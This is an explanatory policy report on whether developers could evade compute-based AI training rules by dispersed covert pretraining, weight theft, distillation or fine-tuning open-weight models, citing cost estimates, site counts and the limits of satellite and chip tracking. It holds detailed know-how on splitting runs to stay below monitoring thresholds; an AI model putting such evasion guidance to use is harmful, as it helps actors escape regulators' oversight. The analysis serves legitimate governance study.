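# Stolen weights, distillation and open-weight fine-tuning as alternatives to covert AI training

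## What an evader wants and the four ways to get it

Covert AI training means training a model in secret from the authorities who would otherwise supervise or forbid it. Several governments require developers to report training runs to a regulator if they use more than a certain amount of computation, and some proposed treaties would require developers to stop past a certain limit. To avoid these rules, a developer could in principle split one large run across many small sites and hope that none of them is noticed.

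An evader wants a capable model that nobody supervises, and a hidden training run is only one way to get it. Other people have already built capable models, so an evader might instead steal one, collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them, or download a model its developer has published and adapt it. Whether a hidden run would still be worth the trouble depends largely on what regulators count and on whether the rule requires a report or forbids the run.

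### Training, weights and FLOP

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the process that sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns general patterns from a huge body of text and other data. Post-training is all the later training that makes the model useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores that steer its later attempts. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a question.

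Weights are worth stealing because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and continue training it without further contact with the company that made it.

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, as its unit of computing capacity and rates it at 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations, and 10,000 of them would need about twelve days. Real runs take longer because no cluster keeps every chip at its peak speed.

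### Where the lines stand

Compute, the usual word for this quantity of calculation, appeals to regulators for practical reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that large runs need conspicuous, power-hungry buildings, that governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and that rules can set limits in FLOP. Data and algorithms lack comparable features that regulators could use. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use.

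The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission may designate a model below it as posing such risk.

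These duties now carry penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. An amendment earlier in the year postponed other parts of the Act but, according to the National Law Review, did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

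California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation). Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. Every developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

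Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a probable cause of human extinction, propose a much stricter treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. Between 10^22 FLOP and those limits, a developer would have to hand over its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would also bar clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities. This goes further than a register of large clusters, which would let owners declare their machines and keep them where they were.

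The chip limit makes a forbidden pretraining run slow on a single unmonitored cluster. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an evader who wanted to finish sooner would have to link several clusters.

All these lines lie below the frontier, the level of the most capable current models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is a hundred times the European line and a thousand times the treaty's. In April 2026, Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), expected tens of models to pass the European line within months. How much compute an evader would have to hide therefore depends on the goal. Matching the frontier by pretraining alone would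 mean concealing something like 10^27 FLOP, whereas breaking the proposed treaty could take about 10^24.

### Reporting rules and caps

The European and Californian laws are reporting rules, which allow large training runs if the developer declares them and meets the attached duties. The treaty's upper limits are caps, which would forbid any training run above them. Such caps exist only in proposals.

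An evader's reasons to hide differ greatly between the two kinds of rule. Under a reporting rule, secrecy lets the developer avoid some paperwork, safety testing and unwelcome attention, and perhaps a dispute over market access. But working in secret adds cost and delay (estimates of the extra cost vary), and it is difficult to sell a model whose existence the developer cannot admit. Secrecy therefore looks like a poor choice for a commercial company. The European duties fall on providers who place a model on the EU market, so a developer that stays out of that market has little to evade. An actor may also train openly in a country with laxer rules or on chips it rents abroad.

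A cap leaves no lawful way to train a new model above the limit, so anyone who wants one must hide the run, defy the treaty or get the capability some other way. Scher and colleagues propose that governments assume any unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence, and they list responses ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project. A cap therefore increases both the motive for covert training and the penalty for it, mostly for actors that could afford a secret programme, especially states.

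Both kinds of rule work only as well as they can be checked. Ansari observes that the existing rules in Europe rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, as did the now-revoked American ones. No government has an independent technical way to confirm those figures, or to tell whether a developer has avoided a threshold by distilling, fine-tuning or splitting a run into several undeclared parts.

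### Why training is easier to watch than use

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few, in a single cluster, to run. Training on that scale leaves construction permits, power contracts and purchase records, while a small cluster can sit in an ordinary office building.

The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unmonitored is 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. That is enough to hold the weights of the top open models, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte. He thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model, once trained, would run on unmonitored hardware. He also points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. For these reasons, he wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models, since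 they could hardly police the models' use afterwards.

A few chips can run a model, but they can't serve millions of users or keep thousands of copies at work. Kryś and colleagues point out that running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at scale still takes specialised chips that mostly sit in large data centres and cost more than most actors can pay. An evader that needs a lot of inference therefore remains fairly visible however it got the weights, but one that needs only a modest amount, such as a criminal group with a single project, does not.

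Training thresholds apply to the stage of AI development that is easiest to detect, but an actor who starts with a finished model skips that stage.

### The four routes

| Route | What the actor needs | What someone else must have done first |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed covert pretraining | Many chips at many small sites, methods for training across slow connections, data, and a skilled team that keeps the secret | Made the chips and published the research |
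| Theft | Access to a developer's systems or the help of an insider, then enough chips to run the model | Trained the model and failed to protect its weights |
| Distillation | A large number of answers from a stronger model, and chips to train a weaker one on them | Trained the stronger model and let others query it |
| Open-weight fine-tuning | A download, a chosen set of data and comparatively few chips | Trained the model and published its weights |

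Dispersed covert pretraining is the only route on which the evader does the most compute-intensive step itself. Low-communication training has made it more plausible. In ordinary training, many copies of a model learn from different portions of the data and constantly merge what they have learned, which requires very fast links between chips. Newer algorithms let the copies work alone for longer and merge less often, and Kryś and colleagues report that this often cuts the traffic by a factor of as much as 500. Groups of chips on different continents have trained models of about 10 billion parameters (weights) over ordinary internet connections. The total amount of computation does not shrink, so the evader still needs the chips and gains only the ability to put them in different places.

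Small sites would appeal to an evader because satellites may miss them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines the enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements, estimates that satellites reliably find only data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls.

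Theft, distillation and open-weight fine-tuning are all ways of copying a model that someone else trained. The copier saves most of the cost of pretraining, but the original model limits how capable the copy can be. A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, a fine-tuner gets what the developer chose to release, and a distiller gets some of the teacher model's ability. How restrictive these limits are is an empirical question. They are acceptable to an actor who only needs to be near the frontier, but probably not to one who wants to surpass everyone else.

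Existing rules regulate the copying routes rather lightly. In Europe, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The law firm note *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, from Slaughter and May, gives a fallback threshold for cases where the modifier cannot know that figure and the original counts as a systemic-risk model. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Few fine-tuning projects come near that. SB 53, on a plain reading, covers people who themselves use more than 10^26 operations, so a company that adapts a downloaded model with less compute falls outside it. It treats the theft of weights as a reportable critical incident only if death or injury results.

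The draft treaty is tighter here, because it classes any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and caps it at 10^23 FLOP. Even so, a fine-tuner could start from a model that nobody could lawfully train from scratch under the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, and both are already free to download. The post-training cap is also easier to break secretly than the cap on training from scratch, since 16 H100s at full speed would pass 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

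## The view that dispersed covert training is a real gap in oversight

Compute rules assume that serious training happens in buildings too large to go unnoticed. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman argues that this assumption is failing. He estimates that a determined developer could train a model above every enacted or draft threshold using only clusters too small for any proposed register. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty, and his paper proposes an amendment to it. Kryś and colleagues share his concern, as does the policy writer Dean Ball, though Ball draws a very different conclusion from it.

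All three arguments depend on low-communication training.

### How distant chips can train one model

Ordinary training needs fast links because the copies of a model must share updates at every step. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, and all the copies then apply the average of these proposed changes, known as gradients. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so larger models have more data to send. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long the exchanges would take for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days. Training needed about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

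In low-communication training, each copy of the model sends only the total change in its weights since the last exchange. The copies average these changes, apply the result and go back to training separately. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known version, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023, and found that copies could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Later versions also compress what is sent, either by rounding the numbers coarsely or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for the next round. Some versions let the chips keep computing during the exchange.

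The model's quality falls as the number of copies grows. Copies that train alone on different data drift apart, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. Rahman pictures two copies descending parallel valleys with a hill between them, so the midpoint of their positions may lie on the hill. By Epoch AI's reading of published experiments, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, the compute needed for a given quality grows roughly as the number of copies to the power 0.2. At 10,000 copies, that is about six times the compute of a centralised run. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 copies. Larger models seem to lose less from averaging than small ones do, which would help an evader.

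### Distributed and decentralised training

People use "distributed training" and "decentralised training" almost interchangeably, which has muddled the policy debate. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed" when one organisation coordinates a run across several distant pools of compute that it controls, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the chips and no central body is in charge.

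Large companies spread training runs over several data centres because it is hard to obtain several gigawatts of electricity in one place. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. NVIDIA tested the approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, splitting 3,072 chips evenly between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept more than 96 per cent of the single-site speed. The test measured speed over links between two professional sites, so it reveals little about training over home connections. Each site still had nearly a hundred times as many chips as the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

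Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research are closer to the second kind, and have the openly political aim of building collectively owned models that can compete with those of the big companies. No project is fully decentralised yet, since somebody still assigns the work or approves the contributors. If one were, governments would face a different problem, because there would be no operator they could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues call this an erosion of "shutdownability", meaning the ability to halt a model's training or use.

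A covert developer would be distributed in this sense. It would own or rent every site, choose the data and keep the finished weights. But it would have to use the volunteer projects' techniques, because a small unregistered site is unlikely to have the private fibre that joins a large company's data centres. The volunteer projects are therefore the best available evidence on whether covert distributed training would work, although none of them is trying to hide.

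### What people have trained in the open

In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Contributors in several countries supplied up to 112 H100 chips. Their machines alternated between about 38 minutes of training and about eight minutes of synchronising, so the chips were training about 82 per cent of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

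INTELLECT-1 showed that the method works over the internet, but the model was weak. In a later comparison, it scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, where random guessing would score about 25. Epoch AI judges its overall ability similar to that of a conventional 1.5-billion-parameter model from about the same time that used a similar amount of compute. Kryś and colleagues add that the early projects mostly aimed to prove feasibility, and that nobody knows how much of the remaining gap further work would close.

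In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported a much stronger result in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system scored each contribution, rejected bad ones and rewarded the rest. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, with about 17 active in an average round. They trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about 70 seconds, although the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. The contributors kept their chips busy about 94.5 per cent of the time by compressing their reports more than 146-fold.

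Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6, and K2, a centrally trained model of similar size, scored 65.5. Covenant-72B trailed both on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data, tokenisers (the software that cuts text into tokens) and training recipes. They suspect that data and recipes explain their model's lower scores. The same differences could equally have raised its other scores, since open collections of training text have improved since Llama-2 came out in 2023.

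Even so, Covenant-72B makes dispersed pretraining hard to dismiss as a laboratory curiosity. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1 and roughly half of what the draft treaty would allow anyone to use. Europe's threshold is still about twenty times higher, and the leading models, at Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP, used about two thousand times as much compute.

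Post-training seems easier to disperse than pretraining, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, which separate machines can do with little contact. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using more than 800 machines to generate attempts and further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the original model, though they could not tell whether dispersal was the cause.

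Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, expects that such networks will probably never use more compute than centralised runs, though he thinks their rapid progress has major policy implications. However, a covert developer with its own money does not depend on volunteers and needs only the training method.

### Why thresholds look vulnerable

Dean Ball set out the argument against compute thresholds in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He already thought thresholds were a poor basis for lasting rules. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually applies to smaller firms. Lawmakers can raise it to spare them, but developers also learn to get more from each operation, so capable models fall below the new threshold. He notes that within 18 months of GPT-4's launch in March 2023, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the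 original on key benchmarks. Models that improve by reasoning for longer when used further weaken the link between training compute and ability.

Dispersed training also offers a way to avoid the count altogether. Ball gives the example of know-your-customer rules, which would require data centres to verify who their large customers are. Lawmakers do not want to burden every small customer, so drafts of these rules apply only above some amount of compute. In Ball's view, an evader would know from that threshold exactly how small to keep each portion of a run. He is mainly worried about some other actor doing this, rather than OpenAI or another leading company.

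Kryś and colleagues call the same manoeuvre "compute structuring", a term that echoes the practice of splitting a bank deposit into parts small enough to avoid a report. Each cloud provider sees only its own customer's portion and has no reason to think it is part of something larger. Detecting the whole operation would require providers to share information, and Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk. They also say they do not know how likely anyone is to attempt it.

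In 2024 Ball was unsure that the scenario was possible, because he did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners, how many sites it could use, or whether it could mix types of chip. Later work has answered some of these questions. Covenant-72B was trained on machines belonging to dozens of unrelated contributors, and Rahman cites experiments in which a single run used several types of chip without losing quality. It is still unclear how many sites a run can use, because the published runs have used roughly 20 at once and the largest hidden runs would need far more.

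Ball also predicted steady progress because almost everyone in the field gains from it: large companies that can't get enough power in one place, universities with a few hundred chips each, and Chinese developers whose hardware is limited by American export controls. That prediction has held up well. An evader would not have to fund the research, since others are developing the method for legitimate reasons and publishing the results.

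Rahman and Ball disagree about the remedy. Rahman wants governments to close the gap by tracking chips more closely, rewarding informants and carrying out inspections. Ball compares attempts to control AI development to the war on drugs, and expects them to push development out of sight. He wants governments to build institutions that can cope with capable AI rather than try to ration it. If dispersed training works as well as Rahman estimates, that also supports Ball's scepticism about thresholds, so the evidence for a gap does not by itself favour stricter monitoring.

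### What a hidden run would cost

Rahman's May 2026 paper is the most detailed attempt to estimate the cost of dispersed evasion. Rahman uses a computer model, fitted to published experiments, to estimate how much useful training a given collection of scattered hardware can do. The paper assumes that every site stays within the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites communicate over consumer-grade internet, and that the authorities are actively searching for them. It considers only pretraining, because that is the hardest stage to disperse.

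The calculation starts with the operations that the chips perform and discounts them twice. The first discount is for dispersal, because copies of the model drift apart and compressed reports lose information. This discount gives the "local-equivalent" compute, the amount that a single cluster would need to do the same work. In symbols, C_local = C_throughput × η, where η is between 0 and 1.

The second discount is for overtraining, which means training a model on far more text than is efficient for its size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, found that any compute budget has a best balance between model size and amount of training text. Small sites lack the memory to hold a large model, so an evader tends to overtrain a smaller one. Rahman multiplies by a second factor, χ, to get C_quality = C_local × χ, the amount of well-balanced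 ordinary training that would produce an equally good model.

| Limit passed (FLOP) | Rule that sets the limit | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in ordinary, well-balanced training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Draft treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

These are the cheapest arrangements Rahman found for exceeding each limit in local-equivalent compute. At 10^25 FLOP, dispersed hardware is about three times as expensive as a single cluster, which would be a nuisance for a company but would not stop a government. Rahman concludes that dispersed training can produce models above every existing or proposed threshold and "as capable as current frontier models".

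The prices are too high in one respect, because laws count every operation a developer performs, with no discount for inefficiency. To obtain 10^26 local-equivalent operations in the most expensive case, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26, so the developer would have broken California's reporting rule well before the run finished. But an evader wants a capable model, and the last column is a better guide to that.

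### How far the estimates hold

The prices cover chips, servers and the equipment that connects them, but not buildings or staff. Rahman acknowledges that operating hundreds or thousands of small sites takes a much larger workforce than operating one data centre, which makes a leak more likely. These extra costs hardly matter for the $1.6 million run but could add a lot to the $3.8 billion run.

A more basic uncertainty is scale. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters, but the estimates extrapolate to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, released after Rahman first built his estimation model, is a partial check. Its contributors compressed their messages far more than the 16-fold he had assumed, without noticeable harm, and he then raised his setting to 150-fold.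 But Covenant-72B used about 20 copies, and drift between copies is the largest source of loss in most of the runs Rahman describes.

The three price estimates are therefore not equally reliable. The run at 10^24 FLOP uses no more copies than researchers have already tried, and needs only a little more than twice Covenant-72B's compute. The estimate for 10^25 goes moderately beyond the evidence. The estimate for 10^26 is almost entirely extrapolation, and Rahman says the precise values are very uncertain above this scale. The 10^26 run also requires splitting the model between sites, and a cautious assumption about the losses from splitting it more finely would roughly halve the quality-adjusted figure for a large run.

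Rahman also lists assumptions that favor the evader, including that enough good text exists. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens of unrepeated text, more than anyone has assembled from the open web, and a model learns less each time it sees the same data.

Time is the assumption with the most influence on the prices. Rahman allows a run to last up to 740 days, a limit that comes from a formula by Epoch AI:

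T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the longest training time that makes sense, and the three terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. A very long run achieves less than a shorter one that starts later with better chips, better methods or more money. At today's pace, with chip performance per dollar growing 1.37-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 3-fold and budgets 3.5-fold, the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman instead assumes the slower growth that the treaty is meant to bring about, with rates of 6, 50 and 3 per cent, which gives the two years.

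This is reasonable for the treaty but fits badly with the European and Californian laws, which operate in today's fast-moving market. A company that wanted to escape those laws would need to finish in months. Scaling in proportion, the $31 million run would then need more than $160 million of hardware, not counting the extra losses from using more copies. Rahman replies that runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months. That may be true of the largest runs compared with the lowest limits, but the cheapest run for each limit barely passes it in two years and would do only about a quarter of the work in six months.

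The European and Californian cases are also awkward for this view, because neither law registers or limits clusters. A developer could train in an ordinary data centre and not report it. Nobody is currently searching for such runs, so there would be no need to hide one by splitting it across tiny sites.

The quality adjustment weakens the claim about frontier models most, because the paper's own numbers then don't support parity with the frontier. In the $3.8 billion case the model is overtrained about 51-fold, and only about one operation in twelve contributes as it would in a well-planned centralised run. The result is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, the same figure the paper gives for GPT-4, from 2023. The paper gives 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, and Sacks's estimate for the leading models of 2026 is about fifteen times that. The same compute produces a better model than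 GPT-4 when used with 2026 methods, but the leading companies have those methods too.

Under these conditions, spending more adds relatively little training value. A $441 million run is worth 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after adjustment, which is less than twice the training value for almost nine times the cost.

With this adjustment, an evader who spent $3.8 billion to pass California's limit in secret would own a model about as good as one that anybody could train openly with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is far below the limit, so the open run would require no filing under that law. The European case is similar, since the $31 million run has an adjusted value below 10^25 FLOP. In Rahman's main comparison, the cheapest run whose adjusted value exceeds the European line costs $441 million. He looked for the lowest cost per raw operation, so a design aimed at quality might do somewhat better.

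Rahman replies that the adjustment is too harsh on moderately overtrained models. Developers often overtrain on purpose, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards and its lifetime running costs are usually comparable to its training costs. This objection is fair where the overtraining is mild, but it doesn't apply at the top of the range, where the ratio of 51 is far beyond what anyone would choose. He also notes that the formula comes from much smaller training runs, so the true penalty could be larger or smaller.

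The case is much stronger under a cap. The hardware to pass 10^24 FLOP costs $1.6 million, and little of the resulting compute is lost to inefficiency. Rahman estimates that $6.3 million would let an evader match the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. Even if these figures were several times too low, a medium-sized company or a wealthy individual could afford the hardware, let alone a state. A treaty that stopped everyone else would also give the evader time to catch up. If methods kept improving by 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes, a secret project capable of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would match GPT-5's training in about three years. Matching a model trained on 10^27 FLOP would take nine or ten years.

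The gap is therefore widest in a world that has already agreed to stop, and at a training scale well below the present frontier. The $6.3 million would roughly reproduce DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download.

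## The view that an evader would take a cheaper route

DeepSeek-V3 is not the only model that an evader could copy instead of rebuilding, and people who doubt that dispersed covert training deserves much worry can turn that into a general argument. In steps, it goes like this:

1. The actor wants to have a capable model and does not care who trained it.
2. Somebody has already trained a model that is good enough for the actor's purpose, and the actor can steal, imitate or download it.
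3. Copying that model takes less money and time than pretraining a new one in secret, and carries less risk of discovery.
4. So the actor copies, and does not pretrain covertly.

The first step concerns motive and is true of only some actors. A criminal gang wants a tool, while a government may also want engineers who know how to build the next one. The second step depends on how much of a teacher's ability distillation passes on, what a thief can do with stolen weights, and how far fine-tuning can push a released model. The third compares prices and risks, and Rahman's estimates cover one side of that comparison. The fourth is a prediction that can be tested against what real developers do.

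### Where the argument comes from

Writers on compute governance have made parts of this case, usually while arguing for something else, but no single author appears to have made it in full.

Part of this view is as old as the detailed proposals for monitoring chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would let inspectors check whether a set of chips had been used in a forbidden training run. Shavit acknowledged that the system would not cover small-scale work, including fine-tuning existing large models. It also would not help once somebody had trained a forbidden model, because others could copy the weights undetected and run them on consumer hardware. These are two of the three copying routes, but Shavit treats them as problems for other laws and does not argue that an evader would prefer them. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*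 (2024) lists both decentralised training and open-weight models among five developments that weaken compute-based oversight.

The claim about cost is plainest in writing on weight theft. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a judgement by Nevo and colleagues that stolen weights could, in some cases, give a malicious actor the full model at "a tiny fraction of the cost of training it".

Kryś and colleagues come closest to comparing the routes. They expect decentralised training to matter more for the spread of AI capabilities if companies stop publishing their models' weights. This implies that downloading is currently the easier way to get a capable model. Even Rahman, who thinks the gap in oversight is real, calls the extra cost of dispersed training "economically unpalatable" today and expects developers to pay it only if regulation gets in their way.

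### Money, time and exposure

The price difference is largest for open-weight models, which cost nothing to obtain. It is harder to estimate for theft, because the thief still has to run the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, imagines training compute stalling at about the level of GPT-4 while developers spend a hundred times more on inference. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year. Running the model at the scale of a leading product would cost much more than that.

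If Sacks's figure for the leading models is right, training compute has not stalled there, but the point about inference still holds. Inference costs make the choice of route matter less, but they don't change which route is cheaper, because an evader who pretrained a model in secret would face the same costs.

Heavy inference may also make a mediocre copy good enough. Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that ten times more inference improves a model about as much as five times more pretraining. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26. Ord warns that many techniques stop producing gains long before that point, and that the gains are greatest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. For an actor with a few hard problems of that kind, an older model could be enough.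 But heavy inference helps a model from a small secret pretraining run as much as it helps a copy.

Copying has a clearer advantage in time. An evader has to choose a model design near the start of a hidden run, and after two years the finished model would have to compete with much newer open-weight models. At the current pace of improvement in pretraining methods, a developer starting when the run ended could get the same result with roughly a ninth of the compute. A treaty that slowed research and stopped open-weight releases would remove most of this disadvantage.

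Whether copying is also safer depends heavily on the size of the hidden run. Rahman's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most pessimistic about an evader's chances of hiding one. It describes a network of tens of thousands of sites, each needing technicians for setup and maintenance, any of whom could report the operation. Rahman thinks such a network is highly unlikely to stay secret under the proposed treaty, which would reward informants and allow surprise inspections.

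Smaller runs need far fewer sites. In Rahman's May paper, passing 10^26 FLOP takes 4,706 sites, or about five times as many if governments adopt his amendment to limit memory as well as computing speed. Passing 10^25 takes 34 sites. Passing 10^24, the draft treaty's limit, takes two sites with 16 chips each, which a handful of trusted people could look after. Copying carries its own risks, since a theft can provoke the victim's government and a distiller has to send its questions through the teacher's own systems. At the smallest scale, therefore, money and quality are stronger reasons to copy than secrecy is.

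### Who owns the chips

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on compute governance, give a different reason to doubt that large hidden runs are likely. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier training run, even one spread over several locations. Governments could track the chips those companies buy, wherever they end up. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and could share that information to catch a customer who splits a run among several providers. Anyone building data centres secretly would need money, sites, scarce chips and long fibre-optic links, which are hard to lay unnoticed.

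Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Among the owners of the remaining 29 per cent, Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, ordinary businesses, research laboratories, and national projects that made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Its data also count rented chips under their owner rather than the customer using them, so they do not show who is training what. Kryś and colleagues say the pooling of customer information that Heim and Pilz have in mind is progressing too slowly.

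According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have a known corporate owner, and about 1.1 million more went to China. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to small, unlisted firms. Still, Rahman's run at 10^26 FLOP needs about 75,000 H100s, so the unaccounted-for chips are more than ten times what an evader would need for a run that expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten add that they cannot rule out a single hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

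The argument about fibre has weakened most, since Covenant-72B was trained without it. Heim and Pilz's argument is strong for anyone trying to match the frontier, which takes so many chips that few can buy them. But a training run at the draft treaty's limit needs 32 chips, and a count of large chip owners would not reveal it.

### How far volunteer networks can grow

If rich evaders are easy to watch, a hidden training run might instead pool compute from many small contributors. In December 2025, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI examined how much compute such a group could gather and concluded that the main obstacle would probably be a shortage of chips rather than slow connections.

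Sevilla found that the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousand times less than his estimate for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close. Sevilla's own estimate is five and a half years, which would be after the end of the decade.

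He then asked whether that growth could last, and used two existing networks as a guide. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend spare computing power to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A hundred days contain about 8.6 million seconds, so a network that held that speed throughout could complete

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.6 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

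That is about as much computation as training GPT-4 took, and several dozen times more than the largest decentralised training runs so far. The figure is generous, because Folding@home reached that speed only at its peak. Kryś and colleagues also warn that its raw speed does not carry over directly to AI training, which makes different demands on the hardware.

The second is Bitcoin, whose contributors join because the network pays them. Sevilla put the cost of installing the network's mining capacity at roughly $30 billion (about 943 units at $30 million each). Bitcoin's mining machines are no use for training AI, but the same sum would pay for an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt. That data centre could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a frontier model when he wrote.

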